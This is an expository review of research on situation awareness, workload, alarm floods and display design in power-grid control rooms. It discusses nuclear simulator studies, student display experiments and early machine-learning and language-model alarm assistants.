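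In earlier sessions, the same people had talked aloud as they worked. From the transcripts, Gooris and colleagues identified 16 kinds of object, 26 actions and 15 pieces of background knowledge that the task required, such as knowing that cutting generation can relieve an overloaded line. They then used the eye tracker to measure attention. In the window for controlling a generator, participants fixated about 38 times on the boxes for entering new settings, for a total of 16.8 seconds. They fixated about 12 times, for 3.6 seconds, on the area that showed the generator's maximum and minimum output. Participants often requested more power than a generator could produce, and got no extra power.

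The link between overlooking the limits and making that error is plausible, and the finding is specific enough for a designer to act on. It is much weaker as a measure of awareness, because people naturally look at the box they are typing in. Gooris and colleagues also note that long fixations may indicate difficulty in extracting information, while the share of time spent on an item may indicate its importance, so a long look could mean that the operator is struggling or is attending to what matters. They had no SAGAT scores to check this against, and compared the eye data with the talking-aloud transcripts instead. They cite studies in which eye measures correlated with awareness scores, but a correlation across a group is not enough to infer one operator's understanding from a gaze record, because an operator can look straight at a wrong symbol and believe it, as Central could have done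 with the faulty breaker symbol.

Researchers can also score the outcome instead of measuring awareness. Wenskovitch and colleagues chose three measures for their trial of a recommender tool: how long the operator took to fix a problem after it appeared, a penalty for how much switching and generation change the fix required, and a penalty for how far equipment remained outside its limits. The penalties allow for the fact that a grid problem usually has several acceptable solutions.

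Outcomes matter most to a utility, but they can conceal poor awareness. An operator may not realise that line 2 between Seattle and Renton will overload if line 1 trips. As long as line 1 stays in service, that operator's results will look perfect, and perhaps better than those of a colleague who saw the danger and paid to move generation. A scenario meant to test projection therefore has to include, at least some of the time, the failure the operator should foresee.

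### Rating workload

Most studies of workload use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. It has six scales, each from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high rating means more load on every scale.

In the full version, people also go through all 15 pairs of scales and choose the scale in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale is its weight. Here is an invented example for an operator after a simulated storm.

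| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **1,120** |

The weighted score is 1,120 divided by 15, or about 75. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which gives 58 here. The average is lower mainly because it counts physical demand as much as time pressure. Readers need to know which version a study used before comparing its scores with those of another study.

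The questionnaire gives one score for the whole task, so ten frantic minutes in a quiet hour may produce a moderate score, even though the operator is most likely to miss something during those minutes. People also rate workload against their own idea of a hard day, which makes it easier to compare one person's scores across conditions than to compare different people's scores under the same condition. There is no agreed score at which an operator counts as overloaded.

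A secondary task can track workload as it changes. The operator handles a simple extra task alongside the main job, and slower or poorer responses to it suggest that the main job is leaving less spare capacity. Guttromson and colleagues proposed varying the number of telephone calls in experiments at PNNL to make scenarios harder. Response times to those calls could also be used to measure workload. If an operator answers within 4 seconds on a calm network and within 20 during an alarm flood, the slower response suggests less spare capacity. But an operator may have good reason to let a call ring, or may answer at once because the call could explain the alarms. A less natural task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, is easier to interpret but adds work that operators don't have in a real control room.

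Heart rate variability, the slight variation in time between heartbeats, is a physical measure of workload. Wenskovitch and colleagues report that studies consistently find less variation when mental workload rises. Heart rate alone is less useful, since it rose with workload in some studies and fell in others.

Researchers calculate the variation in several ways. The simplest measure, SDNN, is the standard deviation of the intervals between beats after faulty readings are removed. Another, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared change from one interval to the next. If four successive intervals last 800, 840, 790 and 830 milliseconds, the changes are 40, −50 and 40, and the RMSSD is about 44 milliseconds. For intervals of 700, 710, 695 and 705 milliseconds, it is about 12. A real calculation would use minutes of data. A third measure, the LF/HF ratio, compares slow fluctuations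 in the heartbeat, at 0.04 to 0.15 cycles per second, with faster ones at 0.15 to 0.4.

A chest harness can collect all this without interrupting anyone, but it can't separate the effects of thinking from other influences on the heart. Breathing, talking, standing up, caffeine and anxiety also change heart rate variability, and operators talk a great deal during a disturbance. Variability also differs widely between people, so researchers need a resting baseline for each participant, and even that baseline may drift over a 12-hour night shift.

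### Too much work, and too little

Researchers have rarely used these instruments with working transmission operators, so the evidence of overload from the grid itself is mostly indirect. FirstEnergy's alarm counts measure how many alarms reached a desk, not how much mental effort they required. The experts whose interviews Guttromson and colleagues studied described an exponential increase in communications when conditions became abnormal. In the tornado simulation, participants told Gooris and colleagues that events were moving too quickly and that they felt short of time, and they often paused to collect their thoughts. There were only three participants, and none was described as a working operator. According to the study for Transgrid, network growth is putting more pressure on control-room staff to make sense of abnormal situations quickly and accurately, but this is a judgement about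 risk rather than a measurement of workload.

There is stronger evidence from other industries that more work produces more errors. Andersen and colleagues cite research from nuclear power in which people made more errors on procedures with more steps. They add that a demanding enough task can cause fatigue within 90 minutes, a small part of a 12-hour shift.

Almost all the evidence on quiet shifts comes from other fields. In Norman Mackworth's classic experiments in the 1940s, people watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and had to report occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists have since found this decline in many monitoring tasks. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews studies in which people gave such tasks high NASA-TLX scores, so a task with little to do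 can still be tiring. In a presentation on human performance, Legatt (2021) uses a model that Hancock and Warm published in 1989, in which people cope well over a broad middle range of demand and begin to fail when there is too much or too little stimulation.

Transmission operators on a quiet night are probably less likely to miss a signal than people watching Mackworth's dial, because they have colleagues to talk to and switching orders to write, and an alarm sounds when a measurement crosses its limit. Their task most like watching the dial is rereading a contingency list that has hardly changed for hours. An operator could well start to skim the list, but a study would have to test that directly, for example by adding one serious new entry late in a simulated night shift.

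Workload and awareness are also hard to separate. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* argues that staying aware takes attention and reasoning, and is therefore part of the crew's workload. If that holds in control rooms, a low workload score could mean either that the tools made the situation easy to follow or that the operator stopped following it. Only measuring awareness at the same time can distinguish the two, which is a good reason to be cautious about any new tool that merely "reduces workload".

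### Does poor awareness explain errors?

Power engineers often treat awareness as a cause of what happens to the grid. For example, *Enhancing situation awareness in power system control centers*, by Panteli, Kirschen and colleagues, sets out to demonstrate how insufficient awareness affects reliability. Some psychologists object that the term explains nothing. In 1995, John Flach warned of circular reasoning, in which investigators blame operators' wrong responses on a loss of situation awareness but infer that loss from the same responses.

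Dekker and Lützhöft made a related objection in 2004, which Guttromson and colleagues adopt. After an accident, an investigator knows which facts mattered and can easily list the ones the operators missed. At the time, those facts were mixed in with hundreds of others, and to the people involved the situation was "often nothing more than normal work". Dekker and Lützhöft would ask why the operators' actions made sense to them, given what they could see and what they were trying to do. Researchers call the process of building a plausible account of events sensemaking.

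Guttromson and colleagues apply the two approaches to an episode from 2003. The state estimator at MISO, the reliability coordinator for much of the American Midwest, was not working properly, and nobody noticed for hours. In their comparison, the traditional approach leads to better training and a repaired estimator, while sensemaking leads to routine cross-checks and more ways to share status information, so that people notice inconsistencies. The second set of remedies is better, because some tool will always fail. But the comparison is a little unfair to Endsley, because an investigator using her three levels could also recommend cross-checks.

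Endsley answered her critics in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015). She treats situation awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from decisions and their outcomes, so a person can understand a situation and still choose badly, or misunderstand it and succeed by luck. She also argues that people's goals and expectations direct what they look for, so her model does not describe data flowing one way into a passive mind. She considers sensemaking part of the model because it is one way people reach comprehension.

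Separating knowledge from outcome breaks Flach's circle only if someone measures the knowledge independently. SAGAT does this because the researcher marks the answers before anyone knows how the scenario will end. Accident investigators have no such measurement. After the blackout of 14 August 2003, they had to infer the operators' awareness from their calls and from what they did or failed to do. "Inadequate situation awareness" in a blackout report is therefore better read as a description of what went wrong than as its cause. The causes, which a utility can fix, are things like a failed tool that nobody noticed.

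If situation awareness is a real and separate thing, scores for it should predict performance. Endsley reviewed 243 studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2019) and concluded that SAGAT and SPAM scores both predict performance, about equally well. Bakdash and colleagues disputed the size of the effect in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020). Endsley had averaged only the statistically significant correlations, which left out about half of those the studies reported. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that this inflated the average by 56%.

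Their criticism is sound, because leaving out weak results inflates the average. The relationship that remains is positive but modest, and the Locher episode suggests a possible reason. An operator could answer a dozen questions about voltages correctly and still fail because of one wrong belief about one breaker. If every question counts equally, that mistake barely lowers the operator's score, so researchers who want to predict performance should choose questions on which the next decision depends.

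Applying even the modest relationship between situation awareness and performance to transmission operators means extrapolating from other fields. Greitzer and Podmore rated a scripted conversation, and Gooris and colleagues had three participants and no independent awareness score. To test the relationship, a utility would need to put enough certified operators through the same simulated disturbances, question them before the critical failure, and see whether those who answered correctly also kept the grid within its limits.

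## Which remedies for alarm floods have been tested?

A remedy for alarm floods can be tested on whether it reduces the number of messages on the screen and whether it helps operators respond better. Utilities usually measure only the number of messages, because the alarm log already contains it. Measuring the response requires operators, a simulator and a scoring method. The main controlled tests of operator response come from nuclear power and synthetic fuels, so they apply to transmission control rooms only by analogy.

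### Deciding what deserves an alarm

When Prince and colleagues surveyed power control centres in 1989, the remedy respondents proposed most often was sorting alarms into categories. Bhatt and colleagues present EPRI's current advice, which is to start a step earlier by writing an alarm philosophy, a set of rules on which conditions need an alarm, how urgent each one is, who may change it, and how the utility will measure the result. Engineers then review the existing alarms one by one, asking what the operator should do about each and how soon. This review is called rationalisation. Low voltage at Moses justifies an alarm because the operator can respond by switching in a capacitor, but an open substation door may not justify one. FirstEnergy listed door alarms among the things it wanted to handle better.

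The document removes no alarms by itself, and the review is slow. EPRI's *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), a guide for nuclear plants, estimated that reviewing a whole plant would cost $200,000 to $300,000 or more, largely for the time of experienced staff. It gave this cost as a major reason why plants with software capable of better filtering had not used that capability.

EPRI also advises transmission companies to split the EMS message stream. Alarms that need action stay in the alarm window, status information moves to a second window, and pass-through information goes straight to the equipment staff who need it. According to Bhatt and colleagues, a utility can do this without replacing or upgrading its EMS. The system generates as many messages as before, but fewer of them interrupt the operator. Some messages are hard to sort. A failed data link may seem to concern only the telecommunications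 staff, but the operator also has to know about it because the values on the screen may be out of date.

Priority levels rank the alarms that remain. The usual target is 5% in the top level, 15% in the middle and 80% at the bottom. FirstEnergy had 6,467 alarms on its worst day, so meeting the 5% target would still have left about 320 top-priority alarms, more than the benchmark maximum for alarms of all priorities combined. Engineers also usually set priorities in advance, but an alarm's urgency depends on the state of the grid. For example, high loading on line 1 between Seattle and Renton is minor when all three lines are in service but serious when line 3 is out.

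### Delays, deadbands and shelving

Chattering alarms have a simple technical fix. In an invented example, a substation has a lower voltage limit of 220 kilovolts, and six readings taken ten seconds apart are 219.8, 220.1, 219.9, 220.2, 219.7 and 220.1. Each reading is on the opposite side of the limit from the last, so the software posts three alarms and three returns to normal within a minute. At that rate, this voltage alone would cause a flood.

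A deadband sets a different threshold for clearing the alarm. If the alarm starts below 220 but clears only above 221, the six messages become one. A time delay makes the software wait until the condition has lasted for a set period before raising the alarm. With a 30-second delay, these readings would produce no alarm, and the operator might not learn that the voltage was hovering at its limit. The alarm for a real voltage drop would also come 30 seconds late. A deadband therefore suits a voltage like this one better, and a delay suits a worn contact that flickers for a second or two.

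Shelving lets an operator temporarily set an alarm aside, for example until a crew has repaired a faulty sensor. The danger is that everyone forgets about it. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, a page for instrument engineers, warns that shelved alarms need controls that bring them back when they become relevant again. An automatic time limit would do this, as would a list of shelved alarms that the outgoing shift must hand over.

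### Suppression and grouping

Other remedies use rules about how alarms relate to the state of the system or to one another. Suppression by operating state hides alarms that are expected in the current state. For example, if line 3 is out for planned maintenance, the software need not report that the line carries no power. This works only if the signal indicating the state is correct. A faulty switch like the one in the Locher episode could mark a live line as out of service, and the rule would then hide real alarms about it.

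Grouping by root cause puts all the messages that result from an event under one heading. The nine messages from the trip of line 3 would become a single entry, "line 3 tripped", which the operator could open to see the rest. The software needs data on which relays and breakers belong to the line, which substations are nearby, and how soon after the trip the resulting messages should arrive. If a transformer at Renton fails for an unrelated reason a few seconds later, the software may hide the transformer's low-voltage alarm in the group.

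The same knowledge lets software report an expected alarm that did not arrive. If the relays at both ends of line 3 operate but only one breaker reports opening, the missing message matters more than the eight that arrived. Such a rule adds an alarm, so a utility that judges its alarm system only by message counts would have no reason to adopt it.

### FirstEnergy's what-if calculation

FirstEnergy tested simple cuts retrospectively on the six-month alarm log from its western switching desk. It first removed the return-to-normal messages, then the two most frequent alarms and two others, and finally all chattering alarms.

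The totals that Bhatt and colleagues give allow a rough estimate of the effect of the first steps. Removing the return-to-normal messages would have cut the desk's total from about 1,522 messages a day to about 786. The two worst points together produced about 327 messages a day. If half of those were also returns to normal, fixing both points would have removed about 164 more and left about 620 a day. The two steps would have cut messages by 59%, though the total would still have been about twice the benchmark maximum of 300. The remaining steps would have lowered it further.

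The cuts would have reduced floods less than the daily total. Removing the returns to normal from line 3 halves the day's count, but they arrive well after the trip, so the first minute stays as crowded as before. An operator who has just switched in a capacitor also uses them to confirm that the voltage has recovered. Moving them to the status window keeps that information available without the interruption.

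These results were all calculated from old data, and the exercise did not test whether operators would miss fewer problems. Chattering alarms and the return-to-normal messages were still on FirstEnergy's list of next steps.

### What a filter can hide

A filter that hides 95% of messages can also hide an important one. The numbers in this example are invented. During one hour of a storm, a desk receives 400 messages, of which eight are important. Without a filter, the operator has nine seconds for each message and notices 60% of the important ones. A filter cuts the list to 20 messages and has a 95% chance of keeping each important one. The operator notices 95% of the important messages on this shorter list. The last row assumes an event that the filter's designers did not foresee, in which the filter keeps only half of the important messages.

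| | Messages on screen | Important messages on screen | Important messages noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 400 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Filter, familiar storm | 20 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Filter, unforeseen event | 20 | 4 | 3.8 |

In a familiar storm, the filter helps the operator notice 50% more important messages. But the chance that it keeps all eight is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so it hides at least one important message in about a third of such storms. Even a filter that kept each important message 99% of the time would hide at least one in about 8% of them. In the unforeseen event, the operator does worse with the filter than without it. The operator would do equally well with or without the filter if it kept about 63% of the important messages.

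The table does not cover whether operators think they are keeping up. An operator who faces 400 messages knows they cannot follow them all, and may check the network diagram or phone a neighbouring control room. An operator who sees only twenty tidy messages gets no sign that they may be missing something.

For this reason, EPRI's nuclear guide favours highlighting alarms over deleting them. In its example, alarms recorded in at least two of three reactor trips at one site form an expected set. The display shows the full list and highlights any alarm outside that set. A transmission company could use its own logs to do the same for the loss of a line or a busbar. This would cost little and keep every alarm in the list, but the list would be just as long, so a highlighted message could still scroll out of sight before anyone reads it.

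### The nuclear simulator study

*The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2000), tested alarm filters on working operators. Twelve volunteers from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, who averaged about ten years of control-room experience, worked in pairs in a full simulator at Halden, Norway. Each of the six crews went through 16 disturbances of 30 to 45 minutes, half simple and half complex, for a total of 96 runs.

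The researchers compared three levels of filtering. The baseline showed every alarm. The lighter filter removed status messages, alarms from equipment that was not running, and alarms for values that only briefly passed a limit. The heavier filter also removed redundant alarms, such as a "high" level alarm once the "high-high" alarm had come in, and alarms that resulted from a cause already on the screen. An expert scored each crew's detections and actions against an ideal response worked out beforehand.

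| Filtering | Alarms remaining | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | about 76 |
| Lighter | about 50% | 68 |
| Heavier | about 25% | 76 |

The filters clearly reduced the number of alarms, but there is no sign that they improved crews' performance. Crews did as well with no filter as with the heavier one, and worse with the lighter one. The researchers called this result puzzling. It may be partly chance, since they ran many statistical tests and accepted a looser threshold for significance than usual. Every crew detected and handled every disturbance, and an index of plant performance did not vary with the alarm design.

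Ten of the 12 operators nevertheless ranked the heavier filter first, and all 12 ranked no filtering last. A utility that relied on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the filter worked.

The study also compared hiding the alarms a filter picks out until an operator asks for them with moving them to a separate screen. Ten of the 12 operators preferred hiding them, because they feared being distracted by a second list or reading it by mistake. They did not want the alarms deleted, since after a reactor trip they use many of them to check that equipment has responded correctly. One operator said that favouring the maximum reduction assumed the filter's logic was 100% correct.

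The researchers measured situation awareness with a version of SAGAT at three points in each run. Hiding the extra alarms improved awareness early in a disturbance but worsened it later. The researchers suggested that crews had lost nothing critical, because their other scores did not suffer. That may be right, but the result is still a reason for caution, because hiding alarms might keep a crew from noticing a second failure late in a disturbance.

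The researchers think the 75% cut made so little difference because operators had other good sources of information and changed their habits. When the message list filled up, operators stopped using it and looked at process diagrams or at tiles, which are indicators that always occupy the same place on the display. Crews scored higher with tiles alone than with a mixture of a few tiles and a list in simple disturbances (88 versus 75), but not in complex ones (70 versus 73).

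This explanation matters for transmission because the study did not test operators with only a message list. The researchers left that condition out because earlier work had found a message list alone unacceptable when there were many alarms. But Bhatt and colleagues found scrolling lists in transmission control centres, so filtering could well help more there than it did at Halden, though transmission operators can also use their network diagram. The study had only six crews, so it could also have missed a moderate benefit from filtering.

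Earlier experiments on nuclear plant alarms, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews in the same report, had mixed results. At Halden in the 1980s, seven crews detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario and 51% of those that came late, and a filter that halved the alarms made little difference. In Japan, nine crews of three identified the initial fault no faster with a system that re-ranked alarms as conditions changed, but found a second fault sooner in three of four scenarios. In an EPRI test, 15 licensed operators missed half as many unusual alarms when a display suppressed the alarms that usually follow a trip.

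Where filtering helped, it mainly helped people notice something unrelated to the event they were already dealing with. Transmission operators have the same problem when messages from one fault bury those from a new one. A fair test for them would include a second fault, because timing only the response to the first could miss the benefit.

### Changing the display instead of the alarms

A test at Sasol's synthetic-fuel plants in Secunda, South Africa, kept all the alarms but changed how they were displayed. Jason Laberge and colleagues published the study in 2014 and summarise it in Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*. Forty-five working console operators each handled six simulated floods of eight to ten minutes. They had to say where the problem was, which alarms were key, and what had gone wrong.

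The floods averaged 110 alarms in ten minutes, but only about 30 of these were distinct. Removing every repetition would have cut the count by almost three quarters and still left three times the threshold rate for a flood. This agrees with an earlier finding by the industry consortium behind the test that better alarm settings shrink floods, but not to a level people can handle.

The researchers compared the usual chronological list with two displays that added an overview of the plant. Both overviews had a separate panel for each equipment area. One showed the newest alarms at the top of each panel, and the other showed them at the right, like a timeline. On all three displays, operators could narrow the detailed list to a single area.

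Operators who picked one area, looked for a pattern in its alarms, answered, and then acknowledged the whole group scored higher. The advantage was greater with the timeline than with the ordinary list. Because the operators chose their own method, the correlation does not prove that the method caused the higher scores. Better operators may have been more likely to choose it.

All of them had learned the method in a two-hour training session, but many went back to their old habits during the test. Some thought they had done better that way, because they did not know about the alarms they had missed. The training had included no feedback on performance, and the researchers recommend adding it.

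Sasol then installed the timeline in a control room for three months. Half the operators at one console and all of them at the other chose to use it, and they asked to keep it afterwards. This is evidence that they liked it, but the nuclear study shows that liking a display is different from performing better with it. Some of the researchers worked for Sasol, which adopted the display on a Honeywell system, or for Honeywell.

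A transmission company could organise alarms by substation or line in the same way. But a storm crossing the whole region would fill many panels at once, whereas the Sasol floods involved at most 11 equipment areas.

### Machine learning and language models

Software that learns from past alarms could do some of this sorting without hand-written rules. Kelly (2024), in *Topic 3 Control Room of the Future*, describes a trial by EPRI, RMIT University in Melbourne and the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO). The team used two months of AEMO's 2023 records, which held 8.8 million alarm entries, mostly about computer systems and communications. Operators marked which alarms belonged to real incidents. A small neural network then learned to recognise such alarms from five features, including substation, alarm type and priority. For each alarm it flagged, the software also showed the most similar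 past incident so that the operator could check the result against it.

The network classified about 93% of the 82 test records correctly. A program that labelled every record "no incident" would have scored 80%, because 66 of the records were not part of any incident. The network's six or so errors could all have been false alarms, or it could have missed six of the 16 records that were part of an incident. Kelly cautions that the sample was small, and AEMO had not put the tool into live use.

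The trial also showed that some major incidents caused no spike in alarms. One, on 8 June 2023, was a type of failure that operators do not normally plan for. A tool that detects only bursts of alarm messages would miss such incidents.

The same project built a first language-model assistant for questions about alarms. AEMO's security rules did not allow the team to use real data, so it used invented alarms. The assistant answered prepared questions correctly, but not freely worded ones. It ran on Llama 3, an open model from 2024 that current models far surpass, so its failures are a poor guide to what such a tool could do now.

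EPRI developed the idea into an application called aLLarMa. Singhvi (2025) explains in *Control Center of the Future* that it stores the alarms and a model of the network in one database. The operator types a question such as "Which alarms are chattering?" The language model turns this into a database query, then puts the matching records into readable sentences. Singhvi lists several obstacles, including security rules, the risk of invented answers, and abbreviations that ordinary language models do not recognise.

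EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) reports that anyone could try a demonstration version online by March 2026. It can find chattering alarms, list alarms by hour and suggest basic actions. A utility can run it on its own machines without an internet connection. EPRI says the design eliminates hallucinations (invented answers) because it keeps the data separate from the language model.

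That claim goes too far. The separation makes the tool much less likely to invent an alarm, but the model can still translate the question wrongly. If an operator asks which alarms at Moses are still active and the model searches for alarms that began in the past hour, the answer will contain only real alarms but will leave out one that has been active since the morning. Showing the query in plain words beside the answer would give the operator a chance to notice the mistake.

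EPRI expects the tool to help operators decide and sort alarms faster, but presents no measurements of either. The tool could help an engineer find the few faulty points that fill a log, as FirstEnergy did by analysis. This would reduce alarms even if no operator used the tool during a flood. Its value during a flood is much less certain, because typing a question and reading the reply takes time.

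SEA-IT, a tool from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly NREL), goes further towards giving advice. In a sample exchange in the laboratory's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), it groups alarms and proposes actions for the operator to accept or refuse. When lines at many substations appear to be down and no measurements are arriving, it asks whether to restart the data link. A broken link is a likely explanation, but a real outage that also cut power to the communications equipment could produce much the same alarms. An operator who simply accepted the suggestion could waste the first minutes of a blackout trying to fix communications.

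## Do better displays help operators see trouble sooner?

Control rooms also show the network in diagrams, maps and tables, and a well-designed display might let an operator see at once where the voltage is low or which line is overloaded. Engineers have proposed such displays for decades, but they have tested far fewer of them on people, mostly students.

### EPRI's review of dispatch centres

In the early 1980s, EPRI paid Stagg Systems and Lockheed to survey 13 power dispatch centres. According to EPRI Journal's *Decision Maps* (1983), the contractors interviewed and observed operators to work out what information the job required, then looked at how each centre organised and displayed it. They also studied how slow or inconsistent computer responses affected operators' decisions.

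The contractors found human-engineering faults that most of the sites shared. The magazine describes two problems of the time. As networks grew, the wall-sized mapboards had become so crowded that they were hard to read and easy to misread. Changes in power flow also took four to eight seconds to appear on the screen, and the magazine warns that waiting more than two seconds may disrupt short-term memory while solving a problem. *Human Factors Review of Dispatch Control Centers* (1982), a set of short notes for the industry, drew on the same survey and also covered stress and relations between staff.

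Stagg Systems' *Human-factors review of electric-power-dispatch control centers. Volume 5* gives advice that still sounds modern. It recommends that control centres turn more of their raw data into meaningful information, show operators less of it so that their options are clear, and keep the rest available on demand. It also recommends that displays suit the state of the grid and the time scale of the task, since planning the next shift and containing an emergency require different information.

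By 1983, at least 20 utilities had used the reports when replacing or modernising their control centres. That shows utilities welcomed the advice, but a survey of existing practice can't show how much any remedy would help. EPRI's own standard was higher. In an editorial on nuclear control rooms in EPRI Journal's *The Human Factor* (1982), John Taylor wrote that an aid that looks valuable to its designer may not help in a working control room, and that operators should test it thoroughly, preferably in a simulator. The best-known experiments on grid displays took place at the University of Illinois and used students as participants.

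### Tables, diagrams and coloured maps

The power engineer Thomas Overbye and the aviation psychologist Douglas Wiegmann led this work. In their 2001 paper with colleagues, *Human Factors Analysis of Power System Visualizations*, 30 electrical-engineering students worked on a simulated network of 30 buses. Each simulated fault pushed the voltage at one or more buses below 95% of nominal. The students had to click on every low voltage to acknowledge it, then switch in a capacitor to correct the problem. The researchers told them that the electrically closest of the seven capacitors was always the right choice.

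One group saw a table of voltages. Another saw a one-line diagram (a schematic map of the network) with the voltage printed beside each bus. The third saw the same diagram with a colour contour, which shades the area around each bus by voltage, as a weather map shades regions by temperature.

The table group acknowledged the low voltages fastest, but by less than a second. They then took almost three times as long as the others to correct them, and switched in more capacitors. A table makes red numbers easy to pick out but doesn't show which capacitor is nearby, so these students had to consult a paper diagram taped to the desk. The contour added no clear benefit to the diagram, probably because a 30-bus map has room to print every number legibly. (The published test statistics correspond to 24 participants, not 30, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

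The researchers then used a network of 118 buses in *Human Factors Aspects of Power System Voltage Contour Visualizations* (Overbye, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2003). Each fault left between one and 13 buses below 96% of nominal voltage. The 43 students had to find and click on the bus with the lowest voltage, then use capacitors to restore all the voltages. An earlier account, *Human Factors Aspects of Power System Voltage Visualizations* (Wiegmann, Rich and colleagues), gives the students' average age as 21 and says they had taken between one and four power-systems classes. Fifteen students saw numbers on the diagram, 14 saw contours, and 14 saw both. The numbers turned red and bold and doubled in height when a voltage was low, so the contours were compared with a fairly good numerical display.

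When fewer than five voltages were low, all three groups found the worst one equally fast. With more low voltages, the numbers group slowed down but the contour group did not. At best, contour users took less than half as long as the numbers group. They also clicked on fewer wrong buses when more than eight voltages were low.

However, the numbers group restored the voltages faster and with fewer capacitors. This surprised Overbye and colleagues, because the task didn't require exact values. It happened partly because the colour sometimes covered the capacitor symbols that the students needed to click. The gap was largest in the six trials where this happened, but the numbers group was still faster in the other 20. The contour displays also took a quarter of a second longer to redraw after each switching action, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

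Under some conditions, showing both numbers and contours produced worse results than showing either alone. Students apparently couldn't ignore the one they weren't using. The researchers suggest a contour on the overview display and a plain substation diagram for switching. This fits control room practice, since operators usually switch equipment from a detailed substation diagram.

Contours should be most useful when low voltages are widespread. On 6 July 1999, the loss of one 85-megawatt generator on the Delmarva Peninsula, on the US east coast, set off about 85 low-voltage alarms in two minutes. The operators immediately cut off customers, which may have prevented the peninsula's voltage from collapsing. But 85 alarms is more than six times the number of low voltages in the hardest student trial, so it is only a reasonable guess that contours would help at that scale.

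The more recent *Reevaluating Contour Visualizations for Power Systems Data* (2023) found a serious fault in contours themselves. The study compared contours with glyphs, separate symbols that each represent one value, by having 30 professional power-system research engineers look for excursions, which are values outside their normal range. The contours distorted the data and lost some extreme values, which significantly affected the engineers' ability to identify excursions. The engineers were also less confident in their judgements with contours. The accompanying data set, *Visualization Encoding Experiments for Power Systems Analysis* (Gruchalla, Molnar and Johnson, 2022), covers one urban distribution network and one large transmission network.

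Contours can hide extreme values because the software colours the space between buses, typically by averaging nearby values. Suppose one bus is at 94% of nominal voltage and its neighbours are at 100%. At a point where the low bus has half the weight, the average is 97%, above the 96% limit in the student experiment. If the buses are crowded together, the low one may be barely visible.

The two results are compatible. The students had already heard a beep and only had to find the worst of several low voltages, and their study compared contours with numbers, not glyphs. A contour can draw attention to a troubled region faster than numbers can, but an operator shouldn't use it to decide whether a particular bus is within limits. Glyphs may serve both purposes, since they can also use colour and don't average values.

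### Moving arrows

Wiegmann, Essenberg and colleagues (2005), in *Human Factor Aspects of Power System Flow Animation*, asked whether arrows that move along the lines help people understand power flows. In one experiment, 88 students worked on a 30-bus network with 43 lines and ten generators. In each of 25 scored trials, the loss of one or more lines overloaded others, and the students had up to two minutes to clear the overloads by adjusting generators. Some students saw the flows as numbers, some as still arrows that were larger for larger flows, and some as arrows that also moved, faster for larger flows. Half the displays added a small pie chart to each line showing its loading as a percentage of its limit.

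When several lines were overloaded, the students who saw moving arrows solved the problem fastest and adjusted the fewest generators. Those who saw stationary arrows were second fastest, and those who saw numbers were slowest. Motion offered no clear advantage on simpler problems.

The pie charts had no significant effect on speed, but they reduced mistakes. Students without them made an average of 3.09 adjustments per trial that worsened, or could have worsened, an overload without relieving another, compared with 1.69 for students with them. The pie charts showed how close each line was to its limit, whereas the size and speed of the arrows depended on the megawatts the line carried. For example, a line carrying 500 megawatts with a limit of 1,000 would have larger and faster arrows than an overloaded line carrying 110 with a limit of 100, although the display did turn the overloaded line's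 arrows red.

The students' NASA-TLX ratings followed a similar pattern. Without pie charts, they rated moving arrows the most demanding display and numbers the least, but with pie charts, they rated moving arrows the least demanding. Movement all over a screen probably distracts people unless something else shows them where to look. The comparison between displays with and without pie charts isn't quite fair, though, because students without pie charts had to acknowledge every overload, while those with them had to acknowledge only the worst.

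In the other experiment, 49 students looked at power sales between 55 areas that roughly represented the grid of eastern North America. The arrows showed power transfer distribution factors, the share of a sale that flows over each connection. If an area sells 100 megawatts and 30 of them cross a connection, that connection's factor is 0.3. The arrows all pointed outward from the seller and inward to the buyer. Students had to find the seller and the buyer and, if the two weren't neighbours, pick out any path between them.

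Moving arrows helped students find the buyer and seller faster and with fewer wrong clicks, but made no difference to how quickly they found a path. Wiegmann and colleagues conclude in one place that arrows moving at speeds proportional to the factors were slightly better, and in another that a uniform speed is best. Neither time nor errors differed significantly between the two, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. The arrows' practical value is also uncertain, since an analyst in a real control centre would presumably know from the schedule who was buying and selling.

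The Illinois group also tested three-dimensional displays of generator output and reserves on a 67-bus network. In *Human Factors Aspects of Three-Dimensional Visualization of Power System Information*, Wiegmann, Overbye and colleagues found that the displays improved students' speed and accuracy on certain tasks, so the benefit depended on the task, as it did with contours and arrows.

### Drawing the limits into the picture

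Colour and motion make existing data easier to see. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, changes what the display shows. The designer starts with the constraints on the system, such as physical laws and equipment limits, and draws them so that operators can see how much room is left before the system reaches a limit.

If lines 1 and 2 between Seattle and Renton are each at 70% of their limit, an ordinary diagram shows two numbers that look safe. An ecological display might stack the two flows in a single bar 140 units high, with a mark at 100, the most that one circuit could carry alone. The bar would stand well above the mark, so the operator could see without arithmetic that the connection would not survive another trip. As generation near Renton rose, the bar would shrink towards the mark.

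This hypothetical display would work whatever had caused the high flow, including causes nobody foresaw. It would be slightly inaccurate, like the mental estimate it replaces. The designer could use the figure from contingency analysis instead, but then any error in the network model would affect the display.

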